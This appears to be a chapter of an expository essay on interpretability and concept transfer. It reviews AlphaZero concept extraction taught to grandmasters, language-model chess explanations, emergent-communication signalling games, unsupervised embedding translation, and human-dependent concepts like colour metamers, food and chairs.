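AlphaZero's search examines many possible lines of play and chooses one. Schut and colleagues assume that something in the network's representations distinguishes the chosen line from the rejected ones. To find it, they look for a list of weights, one for each number in a layer, that gives the chosen line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step.

Suppose the network represents each position with three numbers. Two moves into the chosen line they are (4, 7, 1), and two moves into a rejected line they are (5, 2, 1). The weights (0, 1, 0) score these positions 7 and 2, so they separate the lines. The weights (1, 1, 3) also work, with scores of 14 and 10, but they involve more of the network than necessary. Schut and colleagues want the smallest weights that do the job, which usually means that most of them are zero:

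minimise Σ|vᵢ| such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here v is the list of weights, and zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the network's representations at step t of the chosen and rejected lines. The scores must also differ by some minimum amount, because otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy the condition. Each resulting v is a *sparse direction*, which is a candidate concept.

Too many answers fit a single comparison, so the researchers added rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen line. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

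They also chose positions where a late-developing concept was likely to matter. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength, which means the stronger version should score about 61 percent against the weaker one. They then kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves.

### Two filters

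Most of the directions found this way are uninteresting because they represent concepts people already have or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero.

For each direction, the researchers collected *prototypes*, other positions where the same direction separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. As the student, they used the latest version of the network that picked AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate directions.

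As a control, the researchers trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students that trained on prototypes learned more. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved one student's play on a concept as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play would have. But the students that trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the control students did. The prototypes may be useful for learning chess in general, in which case not all of the improvement came from one particular concept.

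The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which each set of representations varied. They then tried to reconstruct each candidate from each set's directions, using the same number from both. A candidate passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better, no matter how many were used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. Out of 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

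A concept that grandmasters' games express nearly as well as AlphaZero's would still pass the novelty filter, so passing doesn't mean that a concept is missing from human chess. The candidate concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gave those games an advantage.

### What the ranks show

Schut and colleagues had another reason to think that AlphaZero encodes knowledge that people lack. They took 17,184 positions from each set of games and compared the *rank* of the network's representations, the number of independent directions they cover. The lists (1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0) have a rank of 1, because each is a multiple of the first. Adding (0, 1) raises the rank to 2.

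In layer 19, AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269 and the human games had a rank of 7,857. The input boards had nearly equal ranks (728 and 730), so a greater variety of boards doesn't obviously explain the difference.

The researchers treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, but it is a poor one because a single odd position can add a direction, and a new concept adds none if it combines existing directions. Rank also measures only the size of each set, so human games could have a lower rank and still cover some directions that AlphaZero's games don't. And since the network learned from AlphaZero's games, it may represent that kind of position in finer detail. A useful baseline would be the difference in rank between two samples of human games, say from the 1950s and the 2010s. If that gap were also 5 percent, the comparison would be weak evidence about machine knowledge.

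### Four grandmasters

All four participants held or had held a world championship title. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then had a fixed amount of time to study AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted four different puzzles per concept. Each puzzle was a prototype position where the player had to find the best continuation. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

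| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The journal version gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 7 of 15, but its reported gain of 6 percentage points matches 7 of 16, as does the preprint's 44 percent. Either way, the fourth grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before. The four grandmasters' combined total rose from 13 solved puzzles to 24.

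The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The journal version gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in an average) of 0.12, which would make the gain seven times its standard error. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. With that split, if each change is a whole number of puzzles and the changes add up to 11, the standard error must be at least about 0.3, and the gain is less than three times that. Luck alone would seldom produce such a gain, but it is much weaker evidence than the published figure suggests. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about one time in nine.

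The researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, but with only four puzzles per concept in each set, one set could easily have been harder by chance.

A bigger problem is that the paper describes no human control group. The machine students had one, and some grandmasters could similarly have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the second test. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the players learned a concept or just learned that these puzzles tend to have strange answers. The journal version acknowledges this possibility but argues that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. That is reasonable, but the first grandmaster solved none of the 12 opening puzzles, and even a general hint to look for something unnatural might have helped that player solve several.

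The study counted a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This suits a study of whether people can learn to think like AlphaZero, but a higher score needn't mean better chess. AlphaZero trains to find the best move against perfect play. A grandmaster also has to consider the clock and the opponent's weaknesses, and might sensibly prefer a simpler move that keeps most of the advantage. Some of the improvement could come from grandmasters setting aside these practical concerns.

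### A concept that one grandmaster partly learned

After being taught one of the concepts, a grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. In one puzzle from before the lesson, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead. In its main line, Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the squares around Black's king, although Black seems to have gained a free move. A few moves later, White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. White then has the better position, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved to h6.

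In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero, playing White, makes a quiet queen move, preparing to advance a pawn in front of its own king. It offers the pawn to open up the position. The grandmaster understood the plan after seeing it but called the pawn's advance "not natural".

It isn't obvious what these two plans have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals, often by placing one's pieces better. This description would fit a great many chess games, and they concede that it may not fully capture the concept.

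Strong players often provoke weaknesses and sometimes sacrifice a queen. AlphaZero is unusual in combining these ideas in positions where doing so goes against the normal principles about material and king safety. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn habits about which ideas belong in which positions, and that AlphaZero formed its own. On this reading, the result supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, because AlphaZero's surprising plans consist of ideas that people already have.

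However, the evidence doesn't settle whether the concept is truly new or a combination of familiar ideas. The researchers point out that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, because the words come from those concepts. Both kinds of idea would therefore sound much the same when described. The two correct answers show that the grandmaster learned some of the concept, but not which kind it was.

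### Concepts that didn't transfer

The lessons failed for five of the 13 concepts, including two where scores fell. Not understanding a concept doesn't easily explain a fall, since a player who learned nothing should do about as well as before. The journal version suggests that the later puzzles may have been harder or that players may have overthought them. Each concept was also taught to only one grandmaster, so a lesson could have failed because the concept was too alien or because that player performed badly that day. Teaching the same concepts to all four grandmasters would have helped separate these explanations, but Schut and colleagues chose to try more concepts because they couldn't tell in advance which ones people could learn.

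Every concept in the study had already passed a test of teachability, so even eight successes out of 13 wouldn't mean that people could learn roughly 60 percent of what AlphaZero knows. If AlphaZero has knowledge that no student can pick up from a few examples, that test would have removed it before any grandmaster saw it.

The 97.6 percent also does not measure how much is unteachable, because it includes familiar concepts and directions that fit only one position. Some knowledge would never have become a candidate, because the search considered only sparse directions and assumed that a single concept explains each plan. The search could have missed a plan that depended on several concepts at once, or on a pattern that no weighted sum can express.

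The machine student is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. It was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same design, so it already represented chess in much the same way as its teacher. A concept that was easy for the student might be hard for a grandmaster, and the filter may have discarded some concepts that people could have learned.

Go players have had longer to learn from machines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes the researcher Marc Lanctot on a 2023 paper, which found that the creative moves of superhuman programs had improved human play. *AI Finds A Way* adds that players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. This learning happened on a far larger scale than the study of four grandmasters and 13 concepts, but it is harder to interpret because a player can copy a good move without learning the concept behind it.

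### From examples to words

Schut and colleagues taught with examples to avoid having to put the concepts into words. Most people would rather have an explanation, and several projects in 2026 used language models to provide one. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) turned a chess program's preferred lines into written plans and tested whether people and language models could use them in play. They found language a promising way to pass on strategy, but found limits to descriptions built purely from chess concepts.

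Because a written explanation can sound convincing and still be useless, Press and Golubev (2026) devised a test in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move kept a modest advantage and an alternative lost it. They showed a language model four boards that followed from each move and asked it to explain the difference using *motifs*, which are yes-or-no properties of a position written as short computer programs.

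The test then used 24 new boards in three groups of eight. One group followed the best move and kept the advantage, and another followed the alternative. The third group, the "nearby negatives", also began with the best move but lost the advantage through a later mistake. These boards looked much like those in the first group, so a motif based on an irrelevant detail would fail on them. For example, "White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5" fitted all the boards that Anthropic's model Fable 5 had seen, but it was also true of every nearby negative. A motif's score is its accuracy on its worst group, so this one scored zero.

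When asked directly, Fable 5 averaged 3.1 percent. Press and Golubev then had it propose general motifs in advance and tested each one on 200,000 positions. They kept those that were true more often for the winning side and didn't overlap too much. To explain a particular move, their program, BinProp, picked the motifs that best fitted the eight example boards. This raised Fable 5's average to 29.6 percent. The other seven models' averages also rose, although one gain was small enough to be chance.

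A program that answered at random would average about 35 percent, more than BinProp's 29.6 percent. It would get about half the boards right in each group, and about 2.8 out of eight in its worst group. Real motifs tend to give the same answer on similar boards, so they often get a whole group wrong at once, which lowers their scores sharply. BinProp's score is therefore not the share of moves it explains, and the comparison between methods is more useful than the percentages. Press and Golubev also built simple position evaluators from sets of ten motifs, and the sets with higher scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which continuation was better.

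Fifteen titled players, none of them a grandmaster, compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 percent of 232 choices, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so the true preference could be even. They only said which explanation was better and, unlike the four grandmasters, didn't have to apply what they had read to a new position.

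BinProp has a language model propose properties of chess positions, then finds which ones go with the positions Stockfish rates highly. It never looks inside Stockfish, and Press and Golubev say they don't claim to describe a chess program's internal reasoning. Most of the properties it finds are standard chess ideas, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops. A few are odder. One compares the share of each side's legal moves that risk losing the piece that moves, which is easy to state but isn't something players normally count. Even so, BinProp searches only what language models can suggest, whereas Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's own representations.

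The method also works for Go, where Fable 5's result rose from 15.9 to 31.4 percent. KataGo supplies the scores, so the explanations are only as good as its evaluations. If KataGo wrongly rated a ring of stones as safe, a motif that correctly identified the danger would lose marks.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a language model to the internal representations of Leela Chess Zero, a chess network that began as an open-source version of AlphaZero. The language model could draw on Leela's representations at every layer while it wrote. It first learned to answer factual questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a given square. It then learned to explain moves by training on examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After that it improved in rounds, each time analysing the positions that its best candidate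 moves led to, combining those analyses into an explanation of the current position, and training on the result.

The finished system, QUEEN, has an estimated rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's online rating in fast games (2730) and far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071. Its explanations come with good moves, which is an advantage over a fluent but weak player, but this doesn't show that the stated reasons come from Leela. QUEEN could get the move from Leela's representations and generate a reason in the style it learned from GPT-5.6 Sol. Other language models judged whether the explanations were coherent, and Cui and colleagues warn about relying on such judges instead of people. A more informative test would be to change the part of Leela's activity that represents a threat to the king, then check whether the threat disappears from QUEEN's explanation and the move also changes.

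## Invented codes and translation without a dictionary

The chess explanations in the last section came from language models, which had learned from human writing. A forest model trained only on sensor readings has no language. Researchers have studied two ways people might still communicate with such a system. One is to give AI programs a reason to invent a code, then check whether people could understand it. The other is to translate between two systems' representations without any examples of matching representations.

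### The signalling game

Experiments on invented codes use a *signalling game*, an idea from the philosopher David Lewis (1969). In a simple version, a program called the sender receives two pictures, one marked as the target, and sends one symbol from a list of 100. A second program, the receiver, gets the symbol and the same two pictures in random order, then picks a picture. If it picks the target, both programs receive a reward.

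The symbols mean nothing at first. If the sender happens to send symbol 17 for a beaver and the receiver happens to pick the beaver, training makes both choices slightly more likely. After enough games the receiver is nearly always right, but that doesn't by itself show that symbol 17 means "beaver".

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. They trained senders and receivers on photographs of 463 kinds of object. The programs received no human language, but they did get some human data, since people had taken the photographs and a network already trained on human labels processed them. When they then replaced the photographs with random noise, which contains no objects, the receiver still picked the target 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

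They also measured which photographs each program represented as similar. The sender's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with the receiver's, but only 0.33 with those of the network that supplied the pictures. That network gave two photographs of avocados a similarity of 0.82, while the sender gave them −0.27. It gave photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone 0.02, while the sender gave them 0.94. So two systems' similarities can match almost perfectly even when both systems group things in a way no person would.

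The sender seems to have used its symbols to compare the two pictures. When Bouchacourt and Baroni switched the target to the other noise picture, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99 percent of the time. A symbol might have meant something like "the one that is darker at the top".

In a harder version of the game, the sender and receiver see different photographs of a beaver, so details of one photograph are less useful. They learned to communicate in only 19 of 100 training runs, compared with 96 in the easier game. The best run scored 83 percent on new photographs, but also 87 percent on noise.

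Bouchacourt and Baroni infer that the programs hadn't learned any object concepts, which goes a little too far, since a program could use object categories when it is shown objects and something else when it isn't. Programs trained on the easier game also scored 72 percent when sender and receiver had different photographs, so their symbols must have carried some information common to photographs of two different beavers. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) adds that most of these experiments use a fixed, pre-trained vision network. The experiments therefore show how a code relates to that network's output, and programs that learned to see for themselves might invent different codes.

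### Long words for common things

Common words tend to be short in every human language that linguists have checked. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues tested whether invented codes have this property. Their sender had to identify one of 1,000 items using a message of up to 30 symbols. The most common item appeared in 13 percent of games, and the rarest a thousandth as often.

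The programs gave the most common items the longest messages, the reverse of what people do. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, messages averaged 29.4 symbols, weighted by how often each item came up. The equivalent figure for English words is 3.7, and the most efficient code possible would average 2.3.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced the preference for long messages to the receiver. Even before training, long messages produced more distinct patterns inside it than short ones did, which made them easier to tell apart. Nothing penalized the sender for using them. People in experiments with artificial languages also prefer longer messages when length takes no extra effort, so the difference between the programs' codes and human languages may come more from the effort of speaking than from how the programs represent the items.

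The researchers then made length costly by training the programs to minimise

error + α × message length

With α at 0.5, the average message length fell to 7.2 and common items got shorter messages. The penalty also made training fail more often, and when it was too large, the programs never developed a shared code.

### From an invented code to English

More recent work suggests that the choice of wrong answers also affects how language-like a code becomes. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025), the receiver used a six-symbol message to pick the target from ten photographs. If the target was a giraffe, the other nine could be random pictures, more giraffes, other animals, or scenes from nine different categories.

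Levy and colleagues then tried to translate the messages into English. They took a language model trained on English and trained it further on the programs' messages and on human captions for the same photographs, without matching captions to messages. The model learned partly by translating text into the other language and back, then comparing the result with the original.

Levy and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human caption, on a scale from 0 to 100. The invented codes scored between 6.1 and 9.2. Messages from untrained programs scored 0.07, and real Chinese captions, translated by the same method, scored 5.7. The code from the game with nine different categories was the easiest to translate. The researchers suggest this game pushes the programs to signal categories, which captions also name. When all ten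 pictures showed giraffes, the programs used fewer of the available symbols, perhaps to signal things like camera angle or the size of the animal.

These are poor translations by ordinary standards. A separate model rated how well each translation fitted its photograph, and the best code averaged 0.19. Real captions scored 0.29 and translations of the untrained programs' meaningless messages scored 0.15, so the best code got less than a third of the way between the two. The captions also told the translator what the messages were likely to be about. When the researchers trained new programs on the same game, different pictures became easy or hard to translate, which suggests that each pair of programs had invented its own code.

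### Matching by shape alone

A forest model has representations even though it doesn't send messages, and the distances between those representations form a shape. If a forester's concepts form the same shape, someone could match the representations to the concepts without first knowing what any representation stands for.

Suppose a forester rates how different four things are from one another, and a researcher measures the distances between four of the model's internal states, K, L, M and N.

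- Forester: oak–beech 2, beech–pine 3, oak–pine 4, pine–stream 6, beech–stream 7, oak–stream 8
- Model: K–L 7, K–M 8, K–N 6, L–M 2, L–N 3, M–N 4

There are 24 ways to pair four concepts with four states. K is the stream, because each is at least 6 from everything else. L and M are 2 apart, like the oak and the beech, which leaves N as the pine. N is 3 from L and 4 from M, so L is the beech and M is the oak. Only this pairing makes all six distances agree.

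A computer does the same by searching for the pairing π with the smallest total mismatch:

mismatch(π) = Σ |d(i, j) − d′(π(i), π(j))|

Here d is the forester's distance between concepts i and j, and d′ is the model's distance between the states paired with them. The correct pairing scores 0. Swapping oak and beech scores 4, and swapping oak and stream scores 14. If the model's distances differed slightly from the forester's, the search could easily swap the two trees, but it still wouldn't swap a tree with the stream.

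If the arrangement were symmetric, with oak and beech both 3 from pine and 7 from the stream, and the model's distances matched, L and M would have identical distances to everything else. Two pairings would then fit perfectly, and the distances couldn't determine which was right. If the four concepts sat at the corners of a square, 8 of the 24 pairings would fit, and if they were all equally far apart, all 24 would. More precise measurements wouldn't help. But if the forester could show the model a single oak and see which state it produced, that would settle the first case.

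Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with real models. For each of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and aeroplanes, they averaged an image model's representations of pictures and a language model's representations of phrases. The two sets of averages can be paired in about 3.6 million ways, and a random pairing gets 10 percent of the pairs right on average. DINOv2, an image model trained without labels or text, gave the best results, with 80 percent of the pairs correct on one set of pictures and 100 percent on another.

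People had sorted those pictures into categories before the averaging. When a program had to form the groups itself, the resulting classifier labelled at most 51 percent of pictures correctly. Accuracy also fell as the number of categories grew, even though the researchers had chosen sets of categories that the two models represented similarly. They name symmetry as one obstacle. Another is that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, may appear in text but not in pictures.

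### Translating between text models

Two models of the same kind of data are easier to match. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between models that turn a passage of text into a list of several hundred numbers. They gave their program, vec2vec, one model's representations of a million passages and another model's representations of a million different passages.

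Vec2vec trains a translator network to meet three main requirements. A second network should be unable to tell translations from real representations. Translating a representation into the other model's space and back should return the original. Passages should stay about as far apart after translation as they were before. When Jha and colleagues removed the second or third requirement, the translator they tested never found the right passage.

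The researchers tested each translator by giving it one model's representation of a new passage and checking which of 8,192 representations from the other model was closest to the translation. The closest one was correct 82 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the pair of models. Three of the five main models were built on the same earlier network, and their representations matched at least 99 percent of the time without translation. The other pairs are the real test because their representations almost never matched without translation, and the translators' accuracy on them also ranged from 82 to 100 percent.

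Jha and colleagues also report *cosine similarities* of 0.74 to 0.92 between the translations and the true representations, where 1 means the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. These scores are weaker evidence of accurate translation than they appear, because a simpler method reached 0.85 on one pair of models while matching almost no passages correctly.

The translators had learned from web searches and Wikipedia passages, and on medical records their accuracy for models built on different networks fell to between 1 and 60 percent. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues trained each translator several times and kept the best. Someone with no paired examples would need another way to tell which translator was best.

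*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got better results with a simpler method that closely resembles the forest example. The method sorts each model's passages into about 20 clusters and matches the clusters by the distances between them. It then uses the matched clusters to estimate a rotation that maps one model's space onto the other's, and refines the estimate. It takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and finds the right passage 96 to 100 percent of the time. A rotation doesn't change the distances between passages, so the method's success is good evidence that these models arrange text in nearly the same shape.

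That is strong support for convergence among text models, but both models had learned from human writing. Their passages also came from one collection, so they covered the same subjects in the same language. A forest model and a forester would have much less in common.

### How far the method reaches

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) tested less similar pairs of models in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, matching seven image models with three language models using a method based on Dar's. They counted how many captions ended up closer to a picture than its true caption did. With 1,000 captions, random matching would put about 500 closer. Their method averaged 154, while CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, averaged less than one. When the pictures and captions came from different collections, their method averaged 236. It usually found the right kind of scene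 but missed the details, which fits the earlier finding that image and language models agree mainly on broad categories.

The same team reran vec2vec on ten pairs of text models. On average, 41 percent of the candidates were closer than the correct one, which is not far from chance. The team averaged over all its training runs instead of keeping the best, which may explain much of the difference from the original results.

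The method also worked on some non-language data. Biologists can describe a blood cell by which genes are active or by which stretches of its DNA are open. When the team matched the two kinds of description without using known pairs, about 9 percent of cells were closer to a given cell than its true match was. Both sets of descriptions came from the same blood sample, though, so their subject matter was identical.

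Across seven scientific fields, the CKA between two models accounted for 69 percent of the variation in how well the method matched them. But calculating CKA requires paired examples, which someone facing an unfamiliar model would not have. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet tell reliably from unpaired data whether a match will work.

### What a translator has to assume

The most general theory of translation without a dictionary comes from a project to understand sperm whales. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) analyzes when a person could translate a language using only recordings of it and a good knowledge of what makes sense in English.

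Their method considers many possible translators and keeps the one whose English output is most plausible overall. A language model can judge plausibility. For example, GPT-3 rated "The calf nursed from its mother" over 1,000 times more likely than the same sentence with "father". A wrong translator might produce a few sensible sentences by luck, but it is unlikely to produce thousands.

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that a correct translator exists among the translators being considered, and that correct translations never look impossible in English. They don't assume that whales and people talk about the same things or that their languages have similar grammar.

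In one of their two simplified models, every sentence states which animal eats which. Suppose an English speaker who knows no Welsh reads "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd siarc eog" and "bwytaodd eog bennog". The first word is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". In the English sentences, only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" means "shark". Sharks also eat salmon, and salmon eat herring, so "eog" means "salmon" and "bennog" means "herring". This again matches the two languages by shape, using facts instead of distances.

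Let n be the number of animals in English and r the number in the other language. Let d be the average number of facts about each animal, α the degree to which the two languages agree on the facts (from 0 to 1), and m the number of sentences available. With at least 99 percent probability, the share of sentences translated wrongly is at most some constant times

log n / (α² d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

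Only the second term shrinks as more sentences come in. If several groups of animals have the same pattern of who eats whom, no number of sentences will tell them apart. Richer languages have fewer such repeats. If the agreement α halves, d must quadruple to keep the first term the same. A complex language therefore needs less agreement than a simple one, which is encouraging for translating a model that represents a great deal about a forest.

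The other model drops all assumptions about structure. It assumes only that some share α of possible texts is nonsense in both languages, like "I died 3 times tomorrow", and it rejects translators that produce such texts. The error is then at most a constant times

log |Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|))

where |Θ| is the number of possible translators and |T| is the number of different texts in the source language. The logarithm of |Θ| is roughly the length of the instructions needed to specify one translator. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the translator is short compared with the language, so this theory assumes ontology mismatch away. The natural latents theorem has the opposite gap, since it puts no limit on the translation's length.

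Both guarantees also leave out the time needed to find the best translator, and Goldwasser and colleagues tested them only on artificial languages. The plausibility rule is also a problem for unfamiliar concepts. If a forest model had found a real regularity that sounds absurd to ecologists, the method would tend to reject the correct translation in favour of a more familiar one. Goldwasser and colleagues raise a related possibility, that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

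Paired examples are easy to collect for an AI model, unlike for a whale. A forester can walk to plot 12, write down what is there and look up how the model represents that plot. Even a few pairs help a lot. With 20 pairs of pictures and captions, the 2026 method did at least as well as five of seven competing methods did with 1,000. *DuoJEPA* (2026) describes two networks that learned from different kinds of satellite image, without any text. A single rotation, fitted to paired images, found an image's partner about 83 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the pairs before fitting the rotation, the result was no better than chance.

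Paired examples help less when only one side has the concept. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid who speaks both English and whale and has to translate a conversation about sonar, a sense that people lack. Her best translation may be "(something about echolocation)".

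## Colour, food and harm: concepts that depend on being human

Many human concepts depend on human eyes, digestion or laws, so a model that has never observed people needs facts about those before it can form the concepts. People have a similar problem with sonar, since they can't fully translate a conversation about a sense they lack. A few hundred numbers about the eye would be enough for some concepts, but for others the model might need to know a great deal about how people live.

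### Colours that only look the same

The light from a leaf is a mixture of wavelengths, and its *spectrum* is the amount of light at each one. *Color constancy in real-world settings* explains that the eye reduces the spectrum to three numbers, the responses of cone cells sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. Many different spectra therefore produce the same three numbers and look identical. Such spectra are called *metamers*.

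For example, pure yellow light (589 nanometres) can look the same as a mixture of yellow-green light (545 nanometres) and red light (670 nanometres). The short-wavelength cones barely respond to any of these. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one unit of yellow light adds 2 to the response of the middle-wavelength cones and 4 to that of the long-wavelength cones. One unit of yellow-green adds 4 to both, and one unit of red adds 2 to the long cones only.

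- One unit of yellow: middle 2, long 4
- Half a unit of yellow-green and one unit of red: middle 2, long 2 + 2 = 4

A person's cones respond identically to the two lights, so both look the same yellow. An instrument that records the whole spectrum shows one peak in the first light and two in the second.

There is no reason for a model trained on full spectra to merge metamers, which are different spectra that look the same colour to people. *Differentiating Biological Colours with Few and Many Sensors* compared an ordinary camera, which records red, green and blue, with a *hyperspectral* camera, which records many narrow bands. The hyperspectral camera gave one spectrum for each point, while each reading from the ordinary camera fitted a set of possible spectra. *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction* (2024) adds that people usually turn to spectral imaging when ordinary colours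 are too similar to tell two materials apart, so merging metamers would defeat the purpose. A leaf short of water can reflect less infrared light while still looking green to a forester, and a good model would keep it separate from a healthy leaf.

Exact metamers are rare in nature, though. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* simulated about 203 million pairs of surfaces under realistic lighting. Someone with normal colour vision would be unable to distinguish only about one pair in 16,000, compared with one in 1,100 for people with a common form of red-green colour blindness. A spectral model and a person would agree about whether almost any two natural surfaces differ in colour. But they could disagree about how different the surfaces are, which matters more for concepts because a word like "green" groups colours that look alike.

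Very little human data is needed to fill this gap. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination published a "standard observer", based on experiments in which people adjusted red, green and blue lights until the mixture matched a target. It consists of three curves, which a few hundred numbers can describe. Given those curves, a model could calculate which spectra look the same to a typical person. It would be wrong about some individuals. The physicist Lord Rayleigh found that certain people need quite different proportions of red and green to match the same yellow.

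### Efficient names for human colours

Research on colour words seems at first to show that human biology matters less than this. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, treated naming as a form of compression. A speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener uses the word to guess the colour. A large vocabulary makes the guesses more accurate but is more complex to use. The best vocabulary minimises

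I(M; W) − β × I(Y; W)

Here I(M; W) is the complexity, the number of bits the word W carries about the speaker's intended meaning M. I(Y; W) is the accuracy, the number of bits W carries about the particular colour Y, and β is the weight given to accuracy.

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested this on colour names from American English and from 110 languages of non-industrialised societies, whose speakers named 330 coloured chips. All the languages came close to the best possible trade-off. Changing β alone produced artificial vocabularies that resembled real ones, with more colour words as β rose. On languages left out of the fitting, the average shortfall from the ideal was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for an earlier theory that measured complexity by counting common colour words.

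Neural networks reach similar trade-offs without being told to be efficient. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, had two networks play a signalling game with the same chips. The speaker sent one of 1,024 words, and the listener used it to choose between the target and another chip. The networks were rewarded only for correct choices. In 60 successful runs, their vocabularies fell close to the theoretical limit and had a complexity of 0.84 to 2.8 bits, within the human range. The networks made a few errors with these vocabularies. The researchers built vocabularies that never led to a mistake, but these were more complex, at 3.1 bits or more.

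When Chaabouni and colleagues trained the networks with smoother signals instead of separate words, the vocabularies became more complex and eventually less efficient. They concluded that efficient colour naming "does not depend on specific biological constraints of humans" and is a general property of communication with separate symbols.

That conclusion holds for the efficiency but not for the colours. Both studies describe each chip by its position in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Two metamers share a position in CIELAB, so the networks couldn't have told them apart. Chaabouni and colleagues also used CIELAB distances to choose which pairs of chips the listener had to distinguish, and to measure accuracy. Human vision was therefore an input to the experiment. Zaslavsky and colleagues acknowledge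 that this space is the one part of their theory specific to colour. A later experiment, *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, uses the same space, along with their colour frequencies and noise level.

Even when networks are given human colour vision, an efficient vocabulary won't necessarily match human categories, because two vocabularies can be equally complex and accurate but draw their boundaries in different places. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) reports that networks produced the most human-like results when they both communicated and passed their vocabulary on to new learners, rather than doing only one. A better test of convergence would give two networks full spectra and reward them for telling materials apart, such as healthy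 and diseased leaves. Their colour words would probably divide up infrared as well.

### Poison, food, chairs and money

Some poisons are nearly universal. Cyanide blocks an enzyme that almost all animals need in order to use oxygen, so a model of proteins and molecules could in principle predict that it is dangerous without any data about people. The danger of chocolate depends more on the species. It contains theobromine, which dogs break down much more slowly than people do, so an amount that a child enjoys can kill a small dog. To classify chocolate correctly, a model would need data on how fast the human liver breaks down theobromine, which is a physical fact about people that could be listed on one line of a data sheet.

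A model could likewise work out from a list of human digestive enzymes that people can live on potatoes but not on grass. This would give it the concept "edible", which is broader than "food". Crickets and horses are edible, but whether someone considers them food depends on where that person grew up, so the model couldn't settle it with more chemistry.

A model needs the shape of a human body to share our concept of a chair. In *Is That a Chair?*, Wu, Misra and Chirikjian (2019) gave a robot a simulated human made of nine rigid parts and 18 joints, without arms or feet. The program first drops an object to find the positions in which it rests stably. It then drops the body onto the object 54 times in each position and checks whether the body lands in something like a sitting posture, with the trunk upright, the thighs level and the back or head supported. If enough drops succeed, the object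 counts as a chair. Wu and colleagues used only 30 example chairs to set up the method. It beat networks that had learned from the appearance of many more objects, provided that neither was given the object's upright orientation.

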